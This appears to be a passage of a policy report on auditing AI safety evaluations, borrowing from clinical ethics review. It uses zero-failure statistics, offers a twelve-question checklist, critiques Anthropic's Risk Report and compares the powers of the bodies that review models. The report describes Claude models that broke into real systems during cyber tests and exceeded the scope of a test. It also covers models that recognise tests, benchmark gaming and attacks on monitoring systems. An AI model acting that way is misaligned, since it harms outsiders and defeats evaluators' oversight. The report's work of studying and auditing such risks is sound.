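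Another remedy is to make tests more realistic, but this can make them more dangerous, as the AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it gave its agents the internet access that a real attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1 it was able to resume most of its evaluation work. An ethics board would recognize this trade-off, because making a study safer is an improvement only if the study can still answer its question.

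### What does a clean record prove?

Surgeons sometimes report that a complication has never occurred in their patients. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that the risk is still not zero. They recommended the statistician Hanley's *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*.

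The rule follows from the chance that all *n* cases go well, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each case has a probability *p* of going wrong. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for small *p* gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers serious harm, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A doctor can reasonably tell the next patient that the risk is probably no more than one in 1,000.

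Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 10,000 test prompts. The upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers is 0.03%, which is lower than the drug's limit. But if users send 100 million similar prompts a day, that limit allows up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

| Test prompts without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day this allows at 100 million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
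| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To bring the limit down to one failure a day, a developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, as many prompts as its users would send in three days. Expert review before release could not feasibly cover that many. Monitoring after release can, but by then any failures affect real people.

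The figure of 30,000 is an upper bound rather than a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire when it feeds into further analysis, such as a decision. It recommends starting from existing knowledge and tracking the full range of uncertainty. But when there are no failures to count, the starting point greatly affects the estimate. If an analyst begins by treating every failure rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, the average estimate after 10,000 clean tests is about 10,000 failures a day. Another common starting point, also meant to assume little, gives about 5,000. If the analyst has strong evidence that an earlier model failed about once in a million prompts, and treats it as applying fully to the new model, the estimate falls to about 99. That estimate depends on the assumption that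 the new model resembles the old one.

All these calculations also assume that the test prompts are independent and representative, as if drawn at random from everything users will ask. Test sets often don't meet this assumption. If testers write 100 prompts and produce 100 slightly reworded versions of each, the resulting 10,000 prompts may provide little more information than the original 100. In the worst case, the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.03%.

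Hostile users break the assumption completely, because they choose their prompts to make the model fail. They keep trying new wordings, and when one works, they can reuse it or post it online. A failure that random testing would find once in a billion prompts can therefore happen thousands of times in an afternoon. The painkiller trial has no equivalent, because no one in it is looking for a dose that will damage a patient's liver.

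For deliberate misuse, the effort an attack takes is a more useful measure than how often random prompts cause a failure. Testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measure something like this. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, but every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. A delay of several hours would deter a casual user much more than a criminal group, so reviewers also need to consider who is likely to attack.

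Developers may not have even a rough probability for the worst dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The chance of that could be one in three or one in a million. The Belmont commission wanted reviewers to distinguish the probability of a harm from its size, but here they would know the size without the probability.

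### Harms that happen together

A ratio of risk to benefit for each person works well when injuries are largely independent. If a new painkiller damages one patient's liver, that does not make the next patient's liver more likely to fail. Harms from AI can be linked. Thousands of hospitals may rely on the same model and run into the same flaw on the same day, and an engineered disease spreads from one victim to the next.

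Two hypothetical models could each cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year. The first causes separate accidents that kill about 1,000 people every year. The second kills nobody in most years, but each year it has a one in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million. In a world of 8 billion people, both carry an annual risk of one death per 8 million people, so comparing the average risk per person would not distinguish them.

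A monitoring committee would be useful for only one of the two models. The first model would almost certainly cause between 900 and 1,100 deaths in its first year, and investigators could notice a pattern after the first few dozen. The developer could then fix or withdraw the model. The second would have a 99.9% chance of a clean record after ten years. The committee would have nothing to report until the epidemic began, and withdrawing the model then would not stop people from infecting one another.

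The two models are equally bad in expected deaths only if the one in 10,000 figure is accurate. But that figure would have to come from judgment rather than from counting past epidemics, and if the true chance were one in 1,000, the second model would be ten times as deadly on average as the first. Nobody would learn of this mistake in time to correct it, which seems a good reason to demand a wider margin of safety for linked and irreversible harms.

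The people harmed may also get none of the benefit, as with the victims of AI-assisted fraud, and adding up everyone's gains and losses hides this. The Common Rule offers little help because it excludes long-range effects. The Belmont Report, by contrast, says that research may affect subjects' families and society at large, and that members of society should recognize the longer-term benefits and risks of new knowledge and procedures.

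### What benefit counts?

The Belmont commission noticed that the phrase "risks and benefits" compares unlike things, because "risk" includes a probability and "benefit" does not. Reviewers should compare possible harms with possible benefits and ask how likely each is. People arguing about AI can easily weigh a 1% chance of disaster against "curing cancer" as though the cure were certain.

Auditors should also count only the benefit that a release adds. When effective anti-nausea drugs already exist, the benefit of a new one is its improvement over them. Bengio and colleagues note that general-purpose AI is already useful in health care, scientific research and education. Most of that benefit would continue if a developer delayed its next model, because people would keep using the current ones.

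Suppose that a new model would save 6,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research beyond what existing models can do. A two-month delay would then mean about 1,000 more deaths. Suppose also that the developer could use those two months to halve the danger of an epidemic from the second hypothetical model. If the yearly chance of the epidemic was one in 10,000, the work would prevent an average of 500 deaths in the first year, fewer than the delay would cause. If the chance was one in 1,000, it would prevent 5,000 deaths and the delay would be well worth it. The decision depends almost entirely on the chance of the epidemic, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting may leave society unprotected.

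Developers can apply the same reasoning to harm and argue that a release adds little danger because similar models are already available. This is sometimes true, and a reviewer should take it into account. But if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one on the market, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Ten small increases could add up to a risk that no reviewer would have accepted in one step. A fixed limit on total risk would avoid this, but someone would have to choose the limit.

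Reviewers should also look for a less dangerous way to get most of the benefit. If nearly all the lives saved would come from medical researchers using the model, the developer could give them access first and delay the public release. The developer's profits should not count in favor of the release, for much the same reason that review boards do not count payments to patients as a benefit of a trial.

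### Justice for users, testers and outsiders

The Belmont Report applies justice at two levels. Researchers must treat individuals fairly, for example by not reserving promising treatments for patients they like. They must also consider whether whole groups carry too much of the burden or get too little of the benefit. An AI safety evaluation that treats individuals fairly can still distribute burdens and benefits unfairly among groups.

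Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks whose questions did not use English or Latin characters so they could include more models. This was reasonable for a study of test design, but it means their study of 56 benchmarks, though unusually broad, provides no evidence about questions written in Arabic or Hindi script. A developer that made the same choice when testing a product for worldwide use would leave many people relying on safeguards that nobody had checked in their language.

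An overall score can hide weaker evidence of safety in one language. If only 200 of a developer's 10,000 test prompts are in Hindi and the model passes all 10,000, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.03% for the whole set but 1.5% for Hindi. Weak safeguards in Hindi would also affect people who don't speak it, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language the safeguards handle worst.

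Someone also has to read the violent or abusive material that testers use to check a model's safeguards. In 2023, Time magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a safety filter. Such workers are usually not human subjects, so an ethics board would have no reason to ask about them. The commission's warning against selecting people for risky research because of their "easy availability" or "compromised position" still seems relevant, since low pay can put workers in that position. Fair treatment would include decent wages, limits on exposure and the freedom to stop without losing the job.

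Developers can spare people much of this work by having another AI model grade the answers, but this reduces validity. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by AI models tended to resemble one another even when they were meant to measure different things. It would be sensible to have people check a sample of the grades, which would expose them to far less of the material than grading every answer.

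**Children** need protection from research risks, but excluding them from studies leaves no direct evidence of how AI affects them. The commission preferred researchers to enroll adults before children. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues enrolled only adults, as did the persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, which recruited registered voters. That was probably right for those studies. But a chatbot may influence a 14-year-old differently, and if researchers never include teenagers, developers will discover the difference only after release. Testers can begin with adults or other AI models playing the part of a teenager, although the results then depend on how convincingly they play it. Testers could then run low-risk studies with teenagers who agree to take part and have their parents' permission. OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers in October 2026, according to its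 *Safety* news page. To judge such measures, reviewers would need results for actual teenage users as well as a description of the new settings.

Early access to a model can be a benefit or a burden. A hospital that gets a strong cyber model before criminals do can find and fix its own weaknesses, but early users also meet the faults that testing missed. The Belmont Report lists accepted ways of distributing benefits, including by equal share, need, effort, contribution to society and merit. A developer that sells early access to the highest bidder satisfies none of these very well. Need seems the most suitable criterion for a cyber model, and it would favor hospitals and water companies that are likely targets and cannot afford large security teams.

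The benefits of AI are very uneven. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. People in those regions would be just as exposed to an engineered epidemic, and a hospital there may have less money to recover from a cyberattack. The commission warned against involving groups in publicly funded research if they were unlikely to benefit from its results. By that standard, a developer that exposes the whole world to a risk owes something to the people who do not use its product. Giving their hospitals early defensive access would be a practical first step.

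## What would a checklist for auditing a safety evaluation ask?

Most of the criteria an ethics board applies to a study can become questions about a safety evaluation, although some have to be interpreted more broadly. The checklist below is an illustration written for this report. No developer or regulator uses it, and nobody has tested whether it helps auditors find faults. Numbers in parentheses refer to the seven criteria in the Common Rule, and "None" marks a question that doesn't come from clinical review.

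### Twelve questions

| Question | Clinical criterion | Evidence that would count as a yes | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it clear what claim the test supports, and which decision depends on it? | Value of the research question (2) | A statement, written before the test, of the danger, the claim and who will use the result | A broad label such as "bias" on a test of one narrow task |
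| 2. Would the result look worse if the danger were real? | Sound research design (1) | The test gives a bad score to a model that testers know to be dangerous | The score mostly tracks general reasoning ability |
| 3. Did the testers try as hard as a determined attacker? | None | A version without refusals, good tools, many attempts, and a record of the time spent | The testers count a refusal as inability |
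| 4. Have the testers measured the effect of evaluation awareness? | None | Runs with and without cues, and a comparison with real use | A remark that awareness "may" matter, with no estimate |
| 5. Did the developer fix its thresholds before seeing the results? | Registering a trial's main outcome in advance (a research norm, not a board criterion) | A dated document that links each result to an action | The developer redefines the threshold once a model gets close |
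| 6. Are people outside the test safe from it? | Minimizing risk (1), extended to people who are not subjects | Someone who did not build the test has tried to reach the internet from inside it | The designers assume that the test is isolated |
| 7. Have the testers ruled out safer ways to get the answer? | Minimizing risk (1) | Written reasons for rejecting a simulated network or a weaker model | Staff reuse last year's setup because it caused no trouble |
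| 8. Does the test cover the people, languages and uses in the claim? | Equitable selection (3) | Separate results, with the number of prompts behind each | One overall score |
| 9. Is someone watching, with the power to stop the test? | Monitoring (6) | Live monitoring, a written limit and a named person | Staff read the logs weeks later |
| 10. Is the tested version the released version? | None | A record of the weights, instructions and filters, and of every later change | The developer tests an early version and never repeats the test |
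| 11. Are the evaluators free of conflicts of interest? | Independent review, from Emanuel and colleagues | A statement of who chose them, who paid, and who could edit the text | The report names an outside evaluator but not the terms |
| 12. Can readers tell what the developer withheld, and whether it matters? | Limits on incomplete disclosure in informed consent (4) | A description of each omission, and the opinion of an outsider who has seen the material | Blank passages with no explanation |

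Ethics boards do not ask about elicitation or evaluation awareness, because a drug works without prompting and cannot recognize a trial. They also do not normally check that the drug tested is the one that will be sold, because regulators of drug manufacturing do that. An AI developer can change a model's weights, instructions or filters after the test, sometimes within days.

The table leaves out consent, its documentation and privacy. An evaluation that uses volunteers, or people's private conversations, needs ordinary ethics review as well.

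The Common Rule requires a study to meet every criterion. That standard suits the questions about outsiders, safer alternatives and stopping, because a bad answer to any of them means the test itself is dangerous. A bad answer to the other questions should usually narrow the claim. If a developer tested only in English, the result still supports a claim about the model's behavior in English, and throwing out the whole evaluation would lose that information.

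The evidence column is at least as important as the questions, because people can sincerely give wrong answers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. If an auditor had asked the designers whether the test could harm outsiders, they would presumably have said no. A quick attempt to load a public website from inside the test would have shown that they were wrong.

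Finding the incidents afterwards took far more work. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

AISI's incident in July 2026 was a different kind of failure, because the testers had left the connection open on purpose. The question would have helped only if someone else could have refused to allow it. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected outsiders in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

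### What do existing instruments find?

Evaluators often leave out the information readers need to answer the question about conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary to go with each evaluation. In it, evaluators would describe themselves, what they tested and how, the access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

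Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Reports usually explained what the evaluators had tested (1.25) but rarely what access and resources they had (0.35). The average for how evaluators were selected and paid was 0.15, because 17 of the 20 reports gave no information about it. Those 17 included every report in the sample by METR and AISI, so independence alone did not lead evaluators to disclose this information.

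Practice has improved in places since then. In a note on its tests of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed the terms of its work, including 10 business days of access to the model. Readers can use this to judge how much testing was possible.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers elicitation and scoring more closely. Its 28 criteria, grouped into six categories, cover topics such as the test's relevance to a real threat, elicitation, human baselines and the interpretation of results. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and outsiders can use it to grade those reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test questions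 and exact elicitation conditions. STREAM covers only benchmarks, so an auditor of an uplift study would need *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead.

Thresholds belong in company policy as well as in individual reports. Most large developers have a frontier safety framework, a document setting out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, each company should state the greatest risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity, and derive pairs of thresholds from it. For example, once a model passes a certain score on a virology test, its safeguards must withstand a certain amount of expert attack. If they don't, the company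 should pause.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without any measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Phrases such as "may consider" left it unclear whether a company would pause. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. They scored written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse than its score.

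An auditor can also check the test questions. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built an AI agent that reads a task's instructions, software environment and grading method and looks for faults. A task might require a program that isn't installed, for example, or reject a correct answer because of an extra line break. The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate was highest for safety and alignment tasks, at 42.2%, and about half of the problems in those tasks concerned grading.

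Faults on this scale can hide real differences between models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and 420 are so badly broken that models fail half of them at random. If a careful model fails 2% of the 580 sound tasks and a careless one fails 10%, their overall failure rates will be about 22% and 27%, so the fivefold difference on the sound tasks will look small.

The 42.2% figure is uncertain because the automated auditor makes mistakes. The maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently listed 21 faults, and the auditor found 14 of them. Only 14 of its 24 findings closely matched the list, though some of the other ten may be real faults that the maintainers missed. Wang and colleagues made two similar comparisons with scientific benchmarks, but none with a safety benchmark. The auditor also runs on a Claude model, so if it were used to check Anthropic's tests, one Anthropic model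 would be auditing the evaluation of another.

None of these four instruments involves deciding whether a planned test is too dangerous to run, which is where an ethics board would start.

### The checklist and Anthropic's Risk Report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), on catastrophic risks from its models. One section covers *misalignment in high-stakes settings*, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend while doing important work. Anthropic rated this risk as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

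METR's reviewers tended to agree, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) bases that agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An auditor using the twelve questions would have found only part of this gap.

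The second question is whether the result would look worse if the danger were real. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. If an evaluation might miss a real danger, a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety.

An auditor who took the question about evaluation awareness seriously would have found part of the gap. Anthropic lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A hurried auditor could tick the box on that basis, but the admission doesn't meet the standard in the table, which requires an estimate of how much awareness changes the results.

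Monitoring is a harder case for the checklist. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with only that version would have judged the monitoring too favorably. The auditor would have learned from the question about withheld material that something was missing, but not that it counted against Anthropic.

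The public version did contain some unflattering evidence about monitoring. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including one in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. It also mentions an eleven-month gap in a classifier that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

A later METR assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a better model for the question about withheld material. The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that the stated reason was to avoid helping other AI developers. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the conclusions, but they could see how much they were taking on trust.

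The questions about elicitation and versions would have shown how much depended on the one argument that Jurkovic and colleagues found persuasive, though they would not have exposed the gap. If testers had underestimated the models' capabilities, the main reason for agreeing with Anthropic would disappear. The argument also goes out of date quickly. The assessment concerned Anthropic's models as of July 15, and the company had released two newer versions of Mythos by November.

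The checklist is too narrow here because it refers to a "released version". The Risk Report also covers models that Anthropic had not released, and a misaligned model could do damage inside the company without being released. For this kind of risk, METR (2026) thought in June that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release.

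The question about thresholds would have been more useful in the Risk Report's section on automated AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous Risk Report, so an auditor would want to know whether the models would have crossed the old one.

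Conflicts of interest were easy to see, since Anthropic was assessing its own models and could veto METR's review. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Knowing this helps a reader decide how carefully to read, but it doesn't show which argument is weak. The remaining questions, about the claim, outsiders, safer alternatives and coverage, would have added little here.

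An auditor also could not have used the checklist to determine whether the conclusion was true, because a conclusion can be true even when the evidence given for it is bad. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR would probably have disagreed from the evidence in that report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model.

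METR found a simpler error in the same report. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when it summarized an internal survey about use of the model. An auditor asking a general question about validity would have missed this unless someone had also recounted the answers.

### Can developers learn to pass?

Once developers know the questions, they can write their reports to fit them. A company could raise its scores on two of the existing instruments by adding a few careful paragraphs, without changing its tests. Staufer and colleagues scored only how fully a report described the evaluation, so a report could get full marks for independent review by stating that there had been none and explaining why. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments without judging their quality.

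For some of the twelve questions, an auditor should want developers to learn how to pass. A developer that isolates its tests, writes down its thresholds in advance and names a person who can stop a run has done something useful, whatever its motive. Similarly, giving surgical patients antibiotics on time works even if the surgeon is only trying to satisfy the hospital. Learning to pass is riskier for the questions about validity and elicitation, because a well-written paragraph can make a weak test look strong.

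Auditors can make this harder by choosing the evidence themselves. Suppose a developer says its testers read every transcript for signs of cheating, and the auditor picks 50 transcripts at random. If the testers missed cheating in 5% of all transcripts, the auditor has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of selecting at least one bad transcript. If they missed it in 1%, the chance is 39%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching careless work but nearly useless for rare dangers, since the chance of selecting a fault that occurs in one transcript in 10,000 is only about 0.5%.

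AI adds a version of this problem that medicine does not have, because a developer can train its model to do well on the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training just taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes a benchmark may end up with one that behaves well mainly on that benchmark. The best protection is probably a set of tests the developer has never seen, though an outside evaluator would have to write new ones regularly as the old ones leaked.

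### Is a safety case better than a list?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with the main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. Stelling and colleagues describe three common kinds of argument for frontier AI. An *inability argument* is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause the harm. A *control argument* is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those capabilities. An *alignment argument* is that the model is unlikely to try to cause the harm.

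Anthropic has been moving toward this format. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR audited in 2025, was an early attempt. The misalignment section of the August 2026 report has eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is an inability argument. Another is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely, which is an alignment argument. Others concern the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

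This structure makes METR's verdict easier to interpret than a list of twelve answers would. Jurkovic and colleagues found the inability argument fairly persuasive and the other two much less so. The inability argument will also be the first to weaken as AI progresses. A developer that relies on it therefore needs better evidence for control or alignment before its models become much more capable. A reader can see this from the argument without knowing the details of any test.

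A developer can also build a safety case around the particular way its model might cause harm, whereas a checklist has the same questions for every model. And if an auditor disputes one claim in a safety case, everyone can see what else depends on it.

But a long argument can look stronger than it is. If a conclusion requires eight independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than this because some of its claims are separate lines of defense and need not all hold. But separate defenses can share a weakness. A model that recognizes tests might behave well during both the alignment assessment and the trials of the monitoring system, which would make both defenses look better than they are.

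Omissions are another problem, because the developer decides what goes into the argument. Anthropic's seventh claim is that its threat modeling is sufficient, meaning roughly that it has considered the important ways things could go wrong. This is probably the hardest of the eight claims to check, since an auditor would have to think of something Anthropic had not. A checklist written by outsiders helps because it contains questions the developer might not have raised.

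Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, has a more basic objection to auditing safety cases now. She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions. She therefore thinks outside investigators should focus less on judging safety cases and more on producing evidence, as scientists do, and should publish as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the evaluators as well as the developers.

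This is persuasive as a plan for research, and METR's criticism of the Risk Report a month later supports it. But developers decide every few weeks whether to release or keep using a model, and they will not wait for the science to mature. If they have to write down their argument, outsiders can at least see what they relied on. An auditor could then apply the twelve questions to each important piece of evidence in the safety case, and report where the evidence is too weak.

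Doing this for every claim in a 186-page report would take a long time, so an auditor could reasonably begin with the claim that supports most of the conclusion. In the August 2026 report, that was the claim about capabilities. The auditor would look first at elicitation, because the strongest part of the argument would be undermined if the model could do more than its testers realized.

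## Who would review a model, and could they stop its release?

In the United States, no outside body has to approve a frontier model before its release. Developers decide for themselves, outside evaluators advise them, and government testing is voluntary. An ethics board has much more power over a clinical study. The US government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, but it used export rules not designed for the purpose.

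### What gives an ethics board its force

The Code of Federal Regulations requires an IRB to have at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist, and someone with no other connection to the institution, even through close family. One person, such as a lawyer from outside, could fill the last two roles. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The board can invite experts, but they can't vote.

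The board can approve a study, require changes or turn it down. If it turns a study down, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. It can send someone to observe the research, and it can suspend or end a study that breaks the board's conditions or has caused unexpected serious harm, though it must again give reasons. The full board generally reviews the studies it oversees at least once a year, unless only data analysis or routine follow-up remains.

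Under Section 46.112, which probably matters most, officials of the institution may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. A hospital director who wants the grant money therefore cannot overrule a refusal. Government-funded research may not start until the institution has certified the board's approval.

These safeguards are weaker than they appear. A five-member board can meet with only three members present, as long as one is a nonscientist, and two of them can approve a study. The member from outside the institution doesn't have to attend, and the other four may all work for the institution whose research they review. One experienced member can approve many low-risk studies alone, although only the full board can reject one.

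Independent boards charge the companies whose studies they review. According to GAO, they handled roughly half of the reviews of new drug research in 2021. The conflict-of-interest rule covers a member's interest in a particular study, but not a board's interest in keeping a customer. Charging fees doesn't prove that these boards are lenient, and a university board has a similar interest in its employer's grants. But a company that finds one independent board too strict can take its next study to another.

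### Who has these powers over a model?

A developer's own release committee is the nearest equivalent to clinical ethics review inside a company. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Such a committee can see more than any outsider and act within hours, but the company sets its powers and can usually change them.

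Outside evaluators such as METR need the developer's permission to review a model, so the developer decides whether there is any outside review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which promise outside evaluation only "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible".

The US government's main model tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers can submit a model to CAISI before release but don't have to. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessments.

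| Power | Ethics board | Developer's committee | Outside evaluator | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See confidential material | The full study plan, and the research itself | Potentially everything | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Require changes | Yes | If the company allows it | No, only recommend them | No, only recommend them |
| Refuse permission | Yes, and officials cannot overrule it | If the company allows it | No | No |
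| Stop something already under way | Yes | If the company allows it | No | No, though its parent department has used export controls |
| Review again | At least yearly for most riskier studies | When the company chooses | If the agreement provides for it | If the developer cooperates |

An evaluator that cannot block a release has to rely mainly on publishing its findings. Even publication can depend on the developer, since Anthropic could veto METR's review of its Risk Report. CAISI may have lost the option to publish in June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

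### How much can an outside evaluator see?

A reviewer who sees only what the developer chooses to show can miss a serious problem. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organization, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

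Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at level 1. They recommend it for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An audit could therefore be as good as any available and still be unable to rule out that the company had misled the auditor. (Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. Their low rating of current practice doesn't obviously serve that interest.)

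Evaluators have since gained more access. In an *embedded assessment*, they work inside the developer's offices with roughly the access of an employee. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The attacks revealed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

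The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators' assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. The developer could redact sensitive details but not unflattering ones, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. This would fix many of the problems with METR's earlier reviews, where the developer had more control over the text.

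The proposal would not let evaluators stop a release. Serious concerns would go to a senior employee, then to the company's board or another oversight body. Government would get involved later, if those failed. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is already common in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But inspectors in those industries usually work for a regulator that can impose penalties or stop operations. An embedded evaluator who found something alarming the day before a release could only try to persuade the company to wait.

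Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard contract terms so that developers cannot shop for a favorable auditor. They also propose an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. If that body also assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on developers, auditors would have much less reason to please the companies they check.

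### Can employees talk to the auditor?

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

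The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

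Nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to settle this, because the company has not published the messages or said exactly which rules the three broke. A company can have good reasons to punish someone for leaking confidential material, even to an evaluator with a contract.

The case is bad for auditing on either account. Much of the value of an embedded assessment comes from conversations with staff, who know which logs to ask for and which safeguards people routinely switch off. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, at least one of them apparently over contact with an evaluator, will probably be more careful about what to volunteer. The researchers said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

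A written agreement made before the assessment could reduce this problem by listing what employees may tell the evaluators and requiring the company to consult someone independent before punishing anyone for such a conversation. California's whistleblower law offers weaker protection here because a conversation with METR might not qualify. The law covers reports of catastrophic danger made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company.

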